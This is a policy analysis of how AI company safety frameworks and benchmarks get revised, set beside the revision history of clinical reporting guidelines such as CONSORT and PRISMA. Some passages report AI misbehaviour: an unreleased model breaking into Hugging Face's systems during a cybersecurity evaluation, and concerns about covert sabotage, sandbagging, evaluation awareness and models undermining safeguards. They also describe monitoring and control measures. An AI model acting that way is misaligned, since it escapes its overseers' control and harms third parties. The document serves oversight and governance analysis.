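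Eriksson and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act relies on benchmarks in several provisions, including those for classifying general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. They criticize a habit of testing a system once, as if the result would stay valid.

### Safety conclusions that rest on limited ability

A risk assessment can depend on low scores even when it covers much more than capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether the company's models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend, and rates the risk low. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which broadly means the ability to do serious damage without being noticed. Further claims concern the models' alignment and Anthropic's safeguards.

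Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument in a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on an internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

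A conclusion that risk is low because models can't do enough damage weakens as models improve, even if nobody finds a mistake in it, because each gain in ability removes part of the reason for it. If the conclusion rested on reliably good behavior instead, a more capable model that behaved the same way might be just as safe. The evidence that models can't do enough damage also comes largely from tests, and a test can't provide that evidence once models score near its maximum.

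The delay before outsiders can check the argument makes this worse. Anthropic's assessment covered its models as of July 15. METR published its review on October 20, 97 days later, by which time Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The limitations Anthropic lists for the assessment include that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

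METR had much more access to Anthropic's data for a later review. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. This doesn't refute the October review, because that threshold concerns a different danger from covert sabotage. But it shows that a model may be close to or past a limit while the overall risk rating stays the same.

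Anthropic's published risk ratings have changed only slightly. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk from that summer's models "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 report raised the rating to low, but allowed that the evidence could still support the earlier one. The available tests changed far more over those ten months than the ratings alone suggest.

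### The case for keeping old tests

Replacing every exhausted test would make it hard to see how fast models are improving. Zero Energy alone can't show how Astra compares with a model from early 2025, because the earlier model would fail. Scores over time on an easier test can show when models began to succeed and how long others took to catch up.

AISI has used The Last Ones in this way for models whose weights anyone can download. In internal evaluations in 2025, AISI found these models 6 to 10 months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks, and it has since measured smaller gaps. The gap matters for safety because a developer can't withdraw a downloadable model or easily control who uses it. A regulator can use the date a closed model first passed the old test to estimate when an open one might.

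Whether an old test is worth keeping depends on why it became less informative. A saturated test can still rank weaker models and show when a new version has lost an ability. A contaminated test is much less useful for tracking progress, because later models may score higher only because they have seen more of the answers. OpenAI asked other developers to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores for this reason. If some tasks are faulty, testers can remove them and rescore older models, provided they kept the models' answers to each task.

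When a test has to be replaced, developers can keep results comparable by running the old and new versions on the same models for at least one release. OpenAI did part of this in September by testing both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on its newer set of V8 flaws. The results showed that Astra did much better than its predecessor on flaws less likely to have been in either model's training data. Readers could not have seen this if OpenAI had run the new test only on Astra.

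## What revisions of company safety frameworks show

Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have changed the thresholds, safeguards and promises in their safety frameworks as well as the tests. A developer can replace a saturated test without making these other changes. The companies have published reasons for many of the revisions, so readers can judge how often a clause changed because AI had advanced.

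A clause is obsolete only if AI has outpaced it. A clause was unworkable from the start if it would have failed, or set its requirement too high or too low, even on the day the company adopted it. A company has loosened a clause if the old wording still worked but the new wording requires less of the company. Companies' explanations for their revisions are evidence of which category applies, but they aren't conclusive, because a company has an interest in presenting a weaker promise as a better one.

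### Anthropic's rules on testing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a change log that goes back to the first version, from September 2023. Most of the changes to testing came in version 2.0, in October 2024.

Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from each threshold. It explained that predefined tests can miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and that its best tests "change frequently enough" to make it impractical for the board to approve them beforehand. Benchmarks such as ExploitBench stay informative only briefly, so it is believable that AI progress had made the old clause obsolete.

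Anthropic also lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six months' worth of improvements made after a model's main training. A fourfold rise in effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient algorithms) would also trigger an assessment. Anthropic had found that the three-month interval made teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. That problem would have existed in 2023 too, so the clause was unworkable from the start. Even so, a six-month interval is poorly suited to the current pace of releases, because Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 all came out within five months in 2026. The current policy deals with this by requiring a broad risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model.

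Version 2.0 also dropped two numerical rules. Anthropic had set aside 1% of compute for elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities, and had required a sixfold safety buffer between the model under test and the threshold. Testers now had to match the effort of likely attackers and estimate informally how further scaling would change the results. Anthropic's general reason was that new research can make a specific method outdated, but it dropped the buffer because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to show how large a buffer should be. That science was no more mature in 2023, so the sixfold figure had never had a firm basis.

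The same version reduced the consequences of crossing the threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources without human help. In the original policy, crossing it automatically triggered the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a strict set of protections against misuse and theft. Under version 2.0, crossing it led only to further testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought these abilities required ASL-3 at the level it had first set. By that account, the threshold changed because it had been set too low, not because advances in AI had made it obsolete.

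Anthropic has had the most trouble with a threshold it introduced in version 2.0, for models that speed up AI research. Version 2.1 split it in two, version 3.0 rewrote it along with the rest of the policy, and versions 3.1 and 3.4 reworded it again. A model now reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research.

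Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double speed, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

The July 2026 revision, version 3.4, clarified that a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools make progress much faster than it would be without them but other sources of progress decline, leaving the overall rate flat. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. A figure such as METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up inside Anthropic is therefore hard to compare with the threshold without also knowing how the overall rate changed.

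Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", so it probably belongs with the clauses that never worked well. Anthropic calls models that cross the threshold "highly capable". Its requirement to obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report applies only to these models, as do its firmest promises to delay development. Any revision that makes the threshold harder to cross therefore also postpones those duties.

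### Anthropic's safeguards and promises

Early versions of the policy listed specific controls for each safety level. Anthropic made the ASL-3 requirements less prescriptive in version 2.0, and in version 3.0 (February 2026) it dropped fixed lists for future levels, calling them "overly rigid". The policy now describes the argument a developer should be able to make. If a model could help a well-funded team create new biological weapons, for example, the developer should argue convincingly that neither using nor stealing the model would make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

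Before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what competitors did. Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own plans from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap contains goals that Anthropic grades publicly but does not treat as binding.

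In its February announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the revision. The first was that its thresholds had turned out more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that they were safe, but passing did not prove they were dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The second reason was slow government action and a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that Anthropic expected no company could meet the highest safety levels alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

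Only some of this is obsolescence. The laboratory trial shows models advancing too fast for one way of gathering evidence, and RAND's finding suggests that one safeguard may never have been achievable by a single company. Politics and competition, by contrast, made the old promise harder to keep, but it was as useful in 2026 as in 2023 to a reader who wanted to know whether Anthropic would hold its models to an absolute standard. Anthropic loosened this promise, as it largely concedes in its own explanation.

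### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

The table compares some of the main clauses in the two published versions of OpenAI's framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Clause | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
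| Condition for release | Risk with safeguards in place is medium or lower | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Development of a model at Critical | Safeguards must bring the risk down to high or lower | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| When to test | Continually, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before any release that might plausibly reach a threshold not already covered |
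| Emergency drills | At least once a year | Replaced by continuous red teaming |

OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often and with less additional training, so it needed automated tests that could keep up, backed by occasional in-depth studies. The 2023 schedule also covered major algorithmic breakthroughs, so it would have included the first reasoning models, but it was less suited to the frequent smaller upgrades that followed.

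Other parts of the 2023 text had never worked well. OpenAI had planned to measure the remaining risk by rerunning its capability tests with the model's safeguards on, an approach it now called "flawed". A model may fail such a test only because it refuses to take part, which is little evidence of whether a determined attacker could get around the refusal. OpenAI replaced the repeat tests with separate assessments of each safeguard. It also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which had played no part in its decisions.

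The removal of persuasion attracted the most attention. In 2023 OpenAI had defined Critical persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Its example tests included whether a model could get employees to submit login details to a fake site or copy the model's own weights. The 2025 version leaves persuasion to other policies. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists among them rules for how the company's models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations.

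Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the change in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, under a headline that OpenAI "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". OpenAI itself said, more narrowly, that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. Under the 2025 criteria, a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

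Persuasion does harm gradually and is hard to measure, which explains OpenAI's decision to stop tracking it better than the definition of severe harm does. That definition hardly changed. In 2023 it covered hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people, and in 2025 it covered the same economic damage or the death or grave injury of thousands. OpenAI gave no evidence that models had become less persuasive or that the old threshold had stopped being informative. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, argues that a society-level response could not cope with persuasion at the Critical level, and that a company should track a risk long before it becomes a problem.

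Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind made the opposite decision and added a threshold for harmful manipulation to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It had published the first version in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025. The new threshold covers models that someone could use to change people's beliefs and behavior on a large scale in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The two companies were building similar models at the time, so a change in the technology probably doesn't explain why OpenAI dropped the subject.

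OpenAI demoted autonomous replication six months after Anthropic did. Anthropic had judged that its threshold was too low, whereas OpenAI thought that nobody yet understood the threat well enough to track it, and moved it to a new list of research topics. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the same list, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and can't be tested outside classified settings.

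A smaller change removed one way for a model to reach High in biology. In 2023, helping an expert develop any new threat, even a weak one, was enough, because OpenAI saw this as an early sign of worse to come. Under the 2025 thresholds, helping experts create a weak new threat would no longer by itself qualify a model as High or Critical.

### Sorting the changes

The table sorts 13 clauses that the two companies weakened, replaced or removed. For each change, it gives the most likely reading and the best argument for a different one.

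| Clause | Changed by | Most likely reading | Best argument for another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests named in advance | Anthropic, 2024 | Outpaced | Loosened: Anthropic now chooses its own evidence |
| Three-month testing interval | Anthropic, 2024 | Unworkable | Loosened: faster releases make frequent testing more useful |
| Sixfold safety buffer | Anthropic, 2024 | Unworkable | Loosened: a rough margin may be better than none |
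| Autonomous replication threshold | Anthropic, 2024 | Unworkable | Loosened: crossing it no longer triggers safeguards |
| Protection against insiders | Anthropic, 2025 | Loosened | Unworkable: theft by staff was never the main danger |
| Fixed safeguard lists for future models | Anthropic, 2026 | Unworkable | Outpaced: threats and defenses both changed |
| Safeguards regardless of competitors | Anthropic, 2026 | Loosened | Unworkable: one company can't reach the highest levels |
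| Automated-research threshold | Anthropic, 2026 | Unworkable | Loosened: the July wording excludes a doubtful case |
| Compute-based testing schedule | OpenAI, 2025 | Outpaced | Loosened: automated tests may be shallower |
| Repeat tests with safeguards on | OpenAI, 2025 | Unworkable | Loosened: readers lost a before-and-after rating |
| Persuasion as a tracked category | OpenAI, 2025 | Loosened | Unworkable: the harm is gradual and hard to measure |
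| Autonomous replication as a tracked risk | OpenAI, 2025 | Loosened | Unworkable: nobody understood the threat well enough |
| Yearly emergency drills | OpenAI, 2025 | Loosened | Unworkable: continuous red teaming may prepare staff better |

On this reading, AI progress outpaced only two of the 13 clauses, or three if one counts the fixed safeguard lists. Six were unworkable from the start, and the companies loosened the other five. Another reader might move several clauses between these last two groups, but few of them could reasonably be called obsolete. A half-life calculated from revision dates would therefore mostly measure something other than obsolescence.

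The table leaves out additions, which are better evidence that AI had changed. Anthropic recalls that language models were "essentially chat interfaces" when it wrote its first policy, but now they browse the web, run code and use computers. It added the threshold for AI research in 2024 and one for helping state weapons programs in 2025. OpenAI's new research topics included sandbagging and models that undermine their own safeguards. These additions show that the frameworks' coverage was becoming obsolete, as the 2019 model card's coverage had.

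### The dispute over living documents

Both companies have called their frameworks living documents from an early stage. OpenAI described its 2023 thresholds as "speculative" and expected to refine them. Critics accept changing a test when a better one appears, but they object that companies also change their promises, and tend to do so when keeping them would soon require a sacrifice.

In 2025, Anthropic narrowed one commitment in its safety framework and dropped another shortly before they would have started to bind. Version 2.2, dated May 14, excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a foreign state from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It put ASL-3 safeguards into effect for its models that same month. Six weeks before the security change, it had dropped a promise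 to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic considered that promise needlessly complicated because capability thresholds don't come in neat steps.

Anthropic defends the security change on the basis of the threat, not the cost. The biological danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thinks they are more likely to gain that access through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards for almost any request, than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so they add little to the risk. For automated research, the main danger is sabotage by the AI system, which does not involve stolen weights.

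This is a serious argument, but it doesn't rest on anything new about the models and would have been just as good in October 2024, when Anthropic specified which attackers the standard covered. It also has a gap, since a single employee who stole a model and published it would give large numbers of people an unguarded copy. Anthropic may be right that this is unlikely. But the clause was still workable, and the revision reduced what the company had to protect against, so "loosened" is the better description.

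Critics can also point to the February 2026 rewrite, in which Anthropic replaced an older, firmer promise partly because the higher requirements were very hard to meet alone. Yet Anthropic says it will try not to make the goals in its new roadmap less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". It could have kept the old promise and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. The new promise is openly weaker, though outsiders can judge it more easily than a strict-sounding one with easy terms.

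The clauses about competitors raise the same problem. Since 2025, OpenAI has been able to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm the release and judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. OpenAI did not invoke this clause in its August and September 2026 statements about Astra, even though delaying the model was costly.

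Anthropic's version instead promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one has strong safety measures. In the second case, Anthropic must at least match those measures. The promise doesn't cover a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic considers this situation likely enough to prepare for, and Anthropic and OpenAI have been releasing leading models within days of each other. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it may pause in other situations too. It says it would "strongly consider" doing so but hasn't promised to.

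The defenders' best evidence is what the companies did while their promises were in force. Anthropic built filters for dangerous biology requests to meet its ASL-3 standard, which proved affordable to implement. Some revisions also made the frameworks stricter. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, its oversight body, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which is otherwise very critical, found the 2025 version better organized and much better on misaligned models inside the company. It objected mainly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI never stated how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

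A framework can be weakened by changes that its version history doesn't record. In 2023 OpenAI assigned the testing, forecasting and monthly risk reports to a dedicated Preparedness team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains, so the report is weak evidence against the company. But disbanding such a team could matter more than many edits to the framework's text.

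The argument that safety frameworks are living documents justifies changes to tests and methods better than changes to promises about conduct, because tests and methods go out of date and a company can replace them without requiring less of itself. A company that changes a promise about conduct should be able to say what it has learned about the systems or the threat since making it. Anthropic's reasons for the 2025 security change don't meet that standard.

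### Astra and the Critical threshold

Old clauses can still work, as OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity showed in August 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent. The threshold had therefore taken effect before further tests confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. By then, OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It released the model on September 3.

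The 2025 revision may have helped the threshold work. In 2023, a model could reach Critical by finding unknown flaws and building working attacks on them "across all software projects" without human help, which hardly any model could be shown to do. In 2025 OpenAI changed the scope to "many hardened real-world critical systems", without giving a reason in its change log. OpenAI's findings about Astra closely match the newer wording. Under the 2023 wording, Astra's rating would probably have depended on an alternative condition in both versions, that a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

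In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said that even the newer threshold sounded "extremely high", but a model met it less than 17 months later.

It is less clear how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while agents were running the ExploitGym cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, cites both this incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. OpenAI later described the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident.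 The clearest effects of the threshold itself are therefore the restrictions on Astra from August 7 and the delay to its release.

OpenAI also followed the clause only in part, or at least in a way that outsiders can't fully check. Its framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but it describes safeguards in detail only for the High level. In August OpenAI publicly set out stricter controls for Astra and let work continue where they were in place. This may satisfy the clause, but the 2025 text contains no Critical standard to compare the controls with.

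The decision to release Astra is just as hard to check. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework doesn't specify a sufficient refusal rate, which is the weakness AI Lab Watch identified in 2025. OpenAI also relied on filters, account monitoring and limits on who could use the model's most advanced abilities, so the refusal rate alone doesn't show how well protected the model was.

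Even so, a threshold with a stated consequence gave outsiders a commitment to hold the company to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defending the slowdown on the grounds that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety. The article contrasts this with Anthropic's position that same month that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. The models and their abilities differed, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI was more careful. But readers could check OpenAI's conduct against a rule published 16 months earlier, while they had to assess a long argument to judge Anthropic's conclusion.

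### Monitoring that covered too little

AI outpaced OpenAI's rules for monitoring its own models. The 2025 framework requires safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses a model rated High in cybersecurity internally on a large scale. In practice, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use of its leading models and on their main reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest. It acknowledged in August that it had not monitored every training run or other use of a model with tools. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, which the framework's requirement for large-scale internal use did not clearly cover.

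In April 2025, OpenAI believed that none of its models could cause severe harm even without safeguards, so a narrow rule was reasonable. It became too narrow once a model under test could break into another company's systems. The framework had warned that a capable model might get past sandboxing or monitoring, but it did not extend the safeguards to every setting where this could happen.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since August 7, the rule for Astra has covered every use of the model with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at each step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30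 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

### OpenAI's promised revision

In the August 18 statement, OpenAI wrote that it needed "a broader approach" that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It promised to "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards for training and for deployment. Less than three months earlier, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which covers the company's legal duties, had still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks.

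Press accounts went further than OpenAI's written statement. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated back to 2023. The statement doesn't use the word "rewriting", though OpenAI may have used it when briefing reporters that day. The 2023 date is also misleading, because the 2025 version had already replaced the tracked categories, the release rule and much of the wording of the thresholds.

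In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical. Astra reached Critical before that update, and OpenAI released it under the existing version. The rule applied as written, but OpenAI had not yet added the Critical safeguards that the rule was supposed to enforce. Critics usually worry instead that companies will rewrite a rule just before it applies.

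On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards during research, internal use and public release. The same week, it rated GPT-6.2 in the three categories it had adopted in 2025. OpenAI appears not to have published a new version of the framework by early December.

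## How clinical reporting guidelines have been revised

Medical researchers have been revising their disclosure standards, called reporting guidelines, for three decades, and they publish detailed records of the changes. Each guideline is a checklist of the minimum a research paper should contain. Groups of researchers and journal editors write the checklists, and each medical journal decides whether to recommend or require them.

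### What CONSORT covers

The best-known guideline is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which covers randomized trials, where chance decides each participant's treatment. It includes a diagram for recording how many people joined the trial, dropped out and were included in the analysis.

One item covers allocation concealment, the steps that keep staff from knowing which treatment the next participant will receive. Staff who know might steer the sickest patients away from a new drug, which would make the drug look better than it is. Readers can judge this risk only if the authors describe the method, such as numbered containers or a central telephone line. Authors often omit these details. *The CONSORT statement* (Moher, Schulz and Altman, 2001) cites a review of 122 antidepressant trials in which only one paper described the randomization adequately.

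CONSORT covers how trials are reported, not how they are run, so a poor trial can satisfy every item if its authors describe its faults honestly. In *CONSORT 2010 Statement*, Schulz, Altman and Moher (2010) hoped that having to reveal weak methods would push researchers toward better ones, but warned that some authors might make up the information the checklist required.

### Four versions in 29 years

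The first version of CONSORT appeared in August 1996, and revisions followed in 2001, 2010 and 2025.

For the 2001 revision, 13 members of the group met in May 1999. They separated some requirements that the first version had combined, such as defining the trial's outcomes and explaining its sample size. They dropped an item on whether the trial had randomized individuals or whole groups, such as clinics, because a separate checklist now covered group trials. They also decided that reporting the trial's funding and registry number was desirable but not essential.

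By 2010 the group had changed its mind about both and included them in the new 25-item checklist. Schulz and colleagues called the changes overall "evolutionary, not revolutionary". The group added a line on changes to a trial's outcomes after the trial began, because studies had shown that authors often replaced the outcomes they had planned to report. It also removed a request, added only in 2001, to report the methods used to improve the quality of measurements. Researchers still use such methods, so that request was not obsolete in the sense used here.

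*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has 30 items. It adds seven items, completely revises three and deletes one, to reflect new research methods and feedback from users. The new items include data sharing, the authors' conflicts of interest, patients' role in designing the trial, and how researchers looked for harms. The deleted item, on whether the findings apply to other patients and settings, is now part of the item on limitations.

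If each lettered line is counted separately, the 2010 checklist has 37 lines and the 2025 checklist has 42. Nine lines are new, and seven old ones were merged into three. Two of the three "completely revised" items came from those mergers. The 2025 checklist still covers every subject on the 2010 list.

After 15 years, hardly anything in the old checklist had become obsolete, but it had developed gaps, much as the 2019 model card had. The revision method may exaggerate this pattern, because the organizers began with a list of possible modifications and additions, which is better for finding gaps than for finding items that are no longer needed.

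### How a revision is made

The 2025 revision began in January 2020, when the CONSORT group met in Oxford with the group responsible for SPIRIT, a companion guideline for protocols, the plans that researchers write before a trial starts. The two groups merged and revised both checklists together.

The organizers first searched the literature for criticisms of the old guidelines and for evidence on what biases trials. This search produced 83 suggestions, and another 85 came from existing guidelines and personal communications. The organizers reduced these to 33 possible changes, including 28 to CONSORT.

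The next step was a Delphi survey, in which experts vote anonymously over several rounds and can reconsider their answers each time. Participants rated each proposal on a five-point scale and could add comments or propose new items. Of 463 people invited, 317 took part in the first round, 303 in the second and 290 in the third. The participants included 198 statisticians and other specialists in research methods, but only 17 patient representatives.

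Thirty people then discussed the survey results in a two-day online meeting in March 2023. Only 14 of the 35 proposals, which included two added in the first round, had reached the target of 80% agreement. The survey was not binding, and the group accepted 11 of those 14 along with four that had fallen short. A smaller executive group settled the wording in April and sent the draft back to the participants for comment.

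The last step before publication was writing a long explanatory paper that gave the reasons for each item and examples of good reporting. It came out with the guideline on April 14, 2025, five years and three months after the Oxford meeting. Hopewell and colleagues asked journals to update their instructions to authors and wrote that nobody should use the 2010 version any longer.

### SPIRIT and PRISMA

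SPIRIT dates from 2013. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) adds two items, revises five, deletes three and merges two, so the checklist now has 34 items. An item on trial monitoring replaced one of the deleted items, which covered auditing.

PRISMA is the equivalent guideline for systematic reviews. A group developed its predecessor, QUOROM, in 1996 but did not publish it until 1999, according to *The PRISMA Statement for Reporting Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses* (2009). *Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses* (Moher, Liberati and colleagues, 2009) replaced QUOROM with a 27-item checklist that added items on the review's protocol and funding.

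The next version, PRISMA 2020, came out in March 2021. In *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021) describe a smaller consultation than CONSORT's, with 110 survey responses and a 21-person meeting. Unlike the CONSORT organizers, they explicitly asked whether to keep, modify or remove each existing item. The new checklist still has 27 items, but many are longer. Authors must now give their full search strategy for every database instead of at least one, and the single item on combining results has become six lines.

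PRISMA 2020 also includes a change that new technology made necessary. Reviewers had begun to use machine learning to pick out relevant studies, so they must now describe any automation tools they used for this. Most of the other changes reflect better methods or higher expectations of openness.

| Revision | Interval between versions | Consensus meeting to publication |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT 1996 to 2001 | 4 years 8 months | 23 months |
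| CONSORT 2001 to 2010 | 8 years 11 months | 38 months |
| CONSORT 2010 to 2025 | 15 years 1 month | 25 months |
| SPIRIT 2013 to 2025 | about 12 years | 25 months |
| QUOROM 1999 to PRISMA 2009 | about 10 years | 49 months |
| PRISMA 2009 to PRISMA 2020 | 11 years 8 months | 30 months |

The intervals between CONSORT versions have grown with each revision, but the work after the consensus meeting has not taken longer. Almost ten years passed between the publication of the 2010 version and the Oxford meeting that preceded the latest revision. The long gaps are therefore mostly due to how long groups wait before starting a revision, though preparing the 2025 version also took about three years.

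### Extensions as an alternative to revision

A group can publish an extension, a short list of extra items for one kind of study, instead of revising the main checklist. Hopewell and colleagues list 19 CONSORT extensions, on subjects ranging from crossover trials to health equity.

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, published in September 2020, presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to CONSORT 2010 for trials of medical AI systems. Authors must state which version of the algorithm they tested, how they handled poor-quality input data, what part people played in operating the system, and what errors it made. Its companion for protocols, described in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020), adds 15 items to SPIRIT 2013.

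CONSORT-AI used the same basic method as the main guideline. Its Delphi survey had 103 participants in the first round and 91 in the second, and a two-day meeting of 31 people then required 80% support for each item. An item on poor-quality data got only 77%, but 97% voted for it after the participants reworded it. The process took about 16 months from registration to publication, so a consensus process doesn't have to last five years, though this task was much smaller because nobody had to reopen the existing items.

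The guideline developers had few published trials to learn from. In May 2019 they found 316 registered trials of AI systems, but only seven had published results. If they had waited for more, they would have known better what authors leave out, but researchers would have kept publishing trials without guidance.

Extensions depend on a main checklist that can change after they are written. In 2010 the CONSORT group kept most of its item numbers because other guidelines referred to them, but in 2025 it renumbered the list. CONSORT-AI's item on the algorithm's version is labeled 5(i) because item 5 of the 2010 checklist covered treatments. In the 2025 checklist, treatments are item 13, and item 5 covers funding and conflicts of interest. Until someone aligns the two, researchers reporting an AI trial have to combine the new checklist with an extension written for the version it replaced.

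The mismatch may be only a minor inconvenience. *Reporting of dog-assisted intervention trials* (2026) reports on an extension whose developers had worked from the 2010 and 2013 checklists when the new versions came out. They compared their items with the new versions and did not have to change any.

A revision can also incorporate material from earlier extensions. CONSORT 2025 did this with extensions on harms, outcomes and non-drug treatments. Two of these dated from 2022, so authors could use their items about three years before the main checklist included them.

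### TRIPOD and the arrival of language models

The TRIPOD reporting guideline, first published in 2015, covers studies of prediction models, such as a formula that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack. Its successor, the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024), covers models built with machine learning as well as traditional statistics. The developers announced the update in April 2019 and published a protocol in March 2021, so the update took about five years.

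During those years, medical researchers began to use large language models. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (2026), which covers radiology research, explains that the earlier AI guidelines don't fully fit these models because a model can give different answers to the same question, and its training data are so broad that they may include the test questions. Researchers therefore need to report details that would not matter for a conventional prediction model.

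A preprint of a further extension, TRIPOD-LLM, appeared in July 2024, only about three months after TRIPOD+AI, so the new guideline for machine learning had a gap almost from the start. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) used an "expedited" Delphi process in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline*. Their checklist has 19 main items and 50 subitems. Of these, 14 main items and 32 subitems apply to every study, and the rest depend on the study's design and what the model does.

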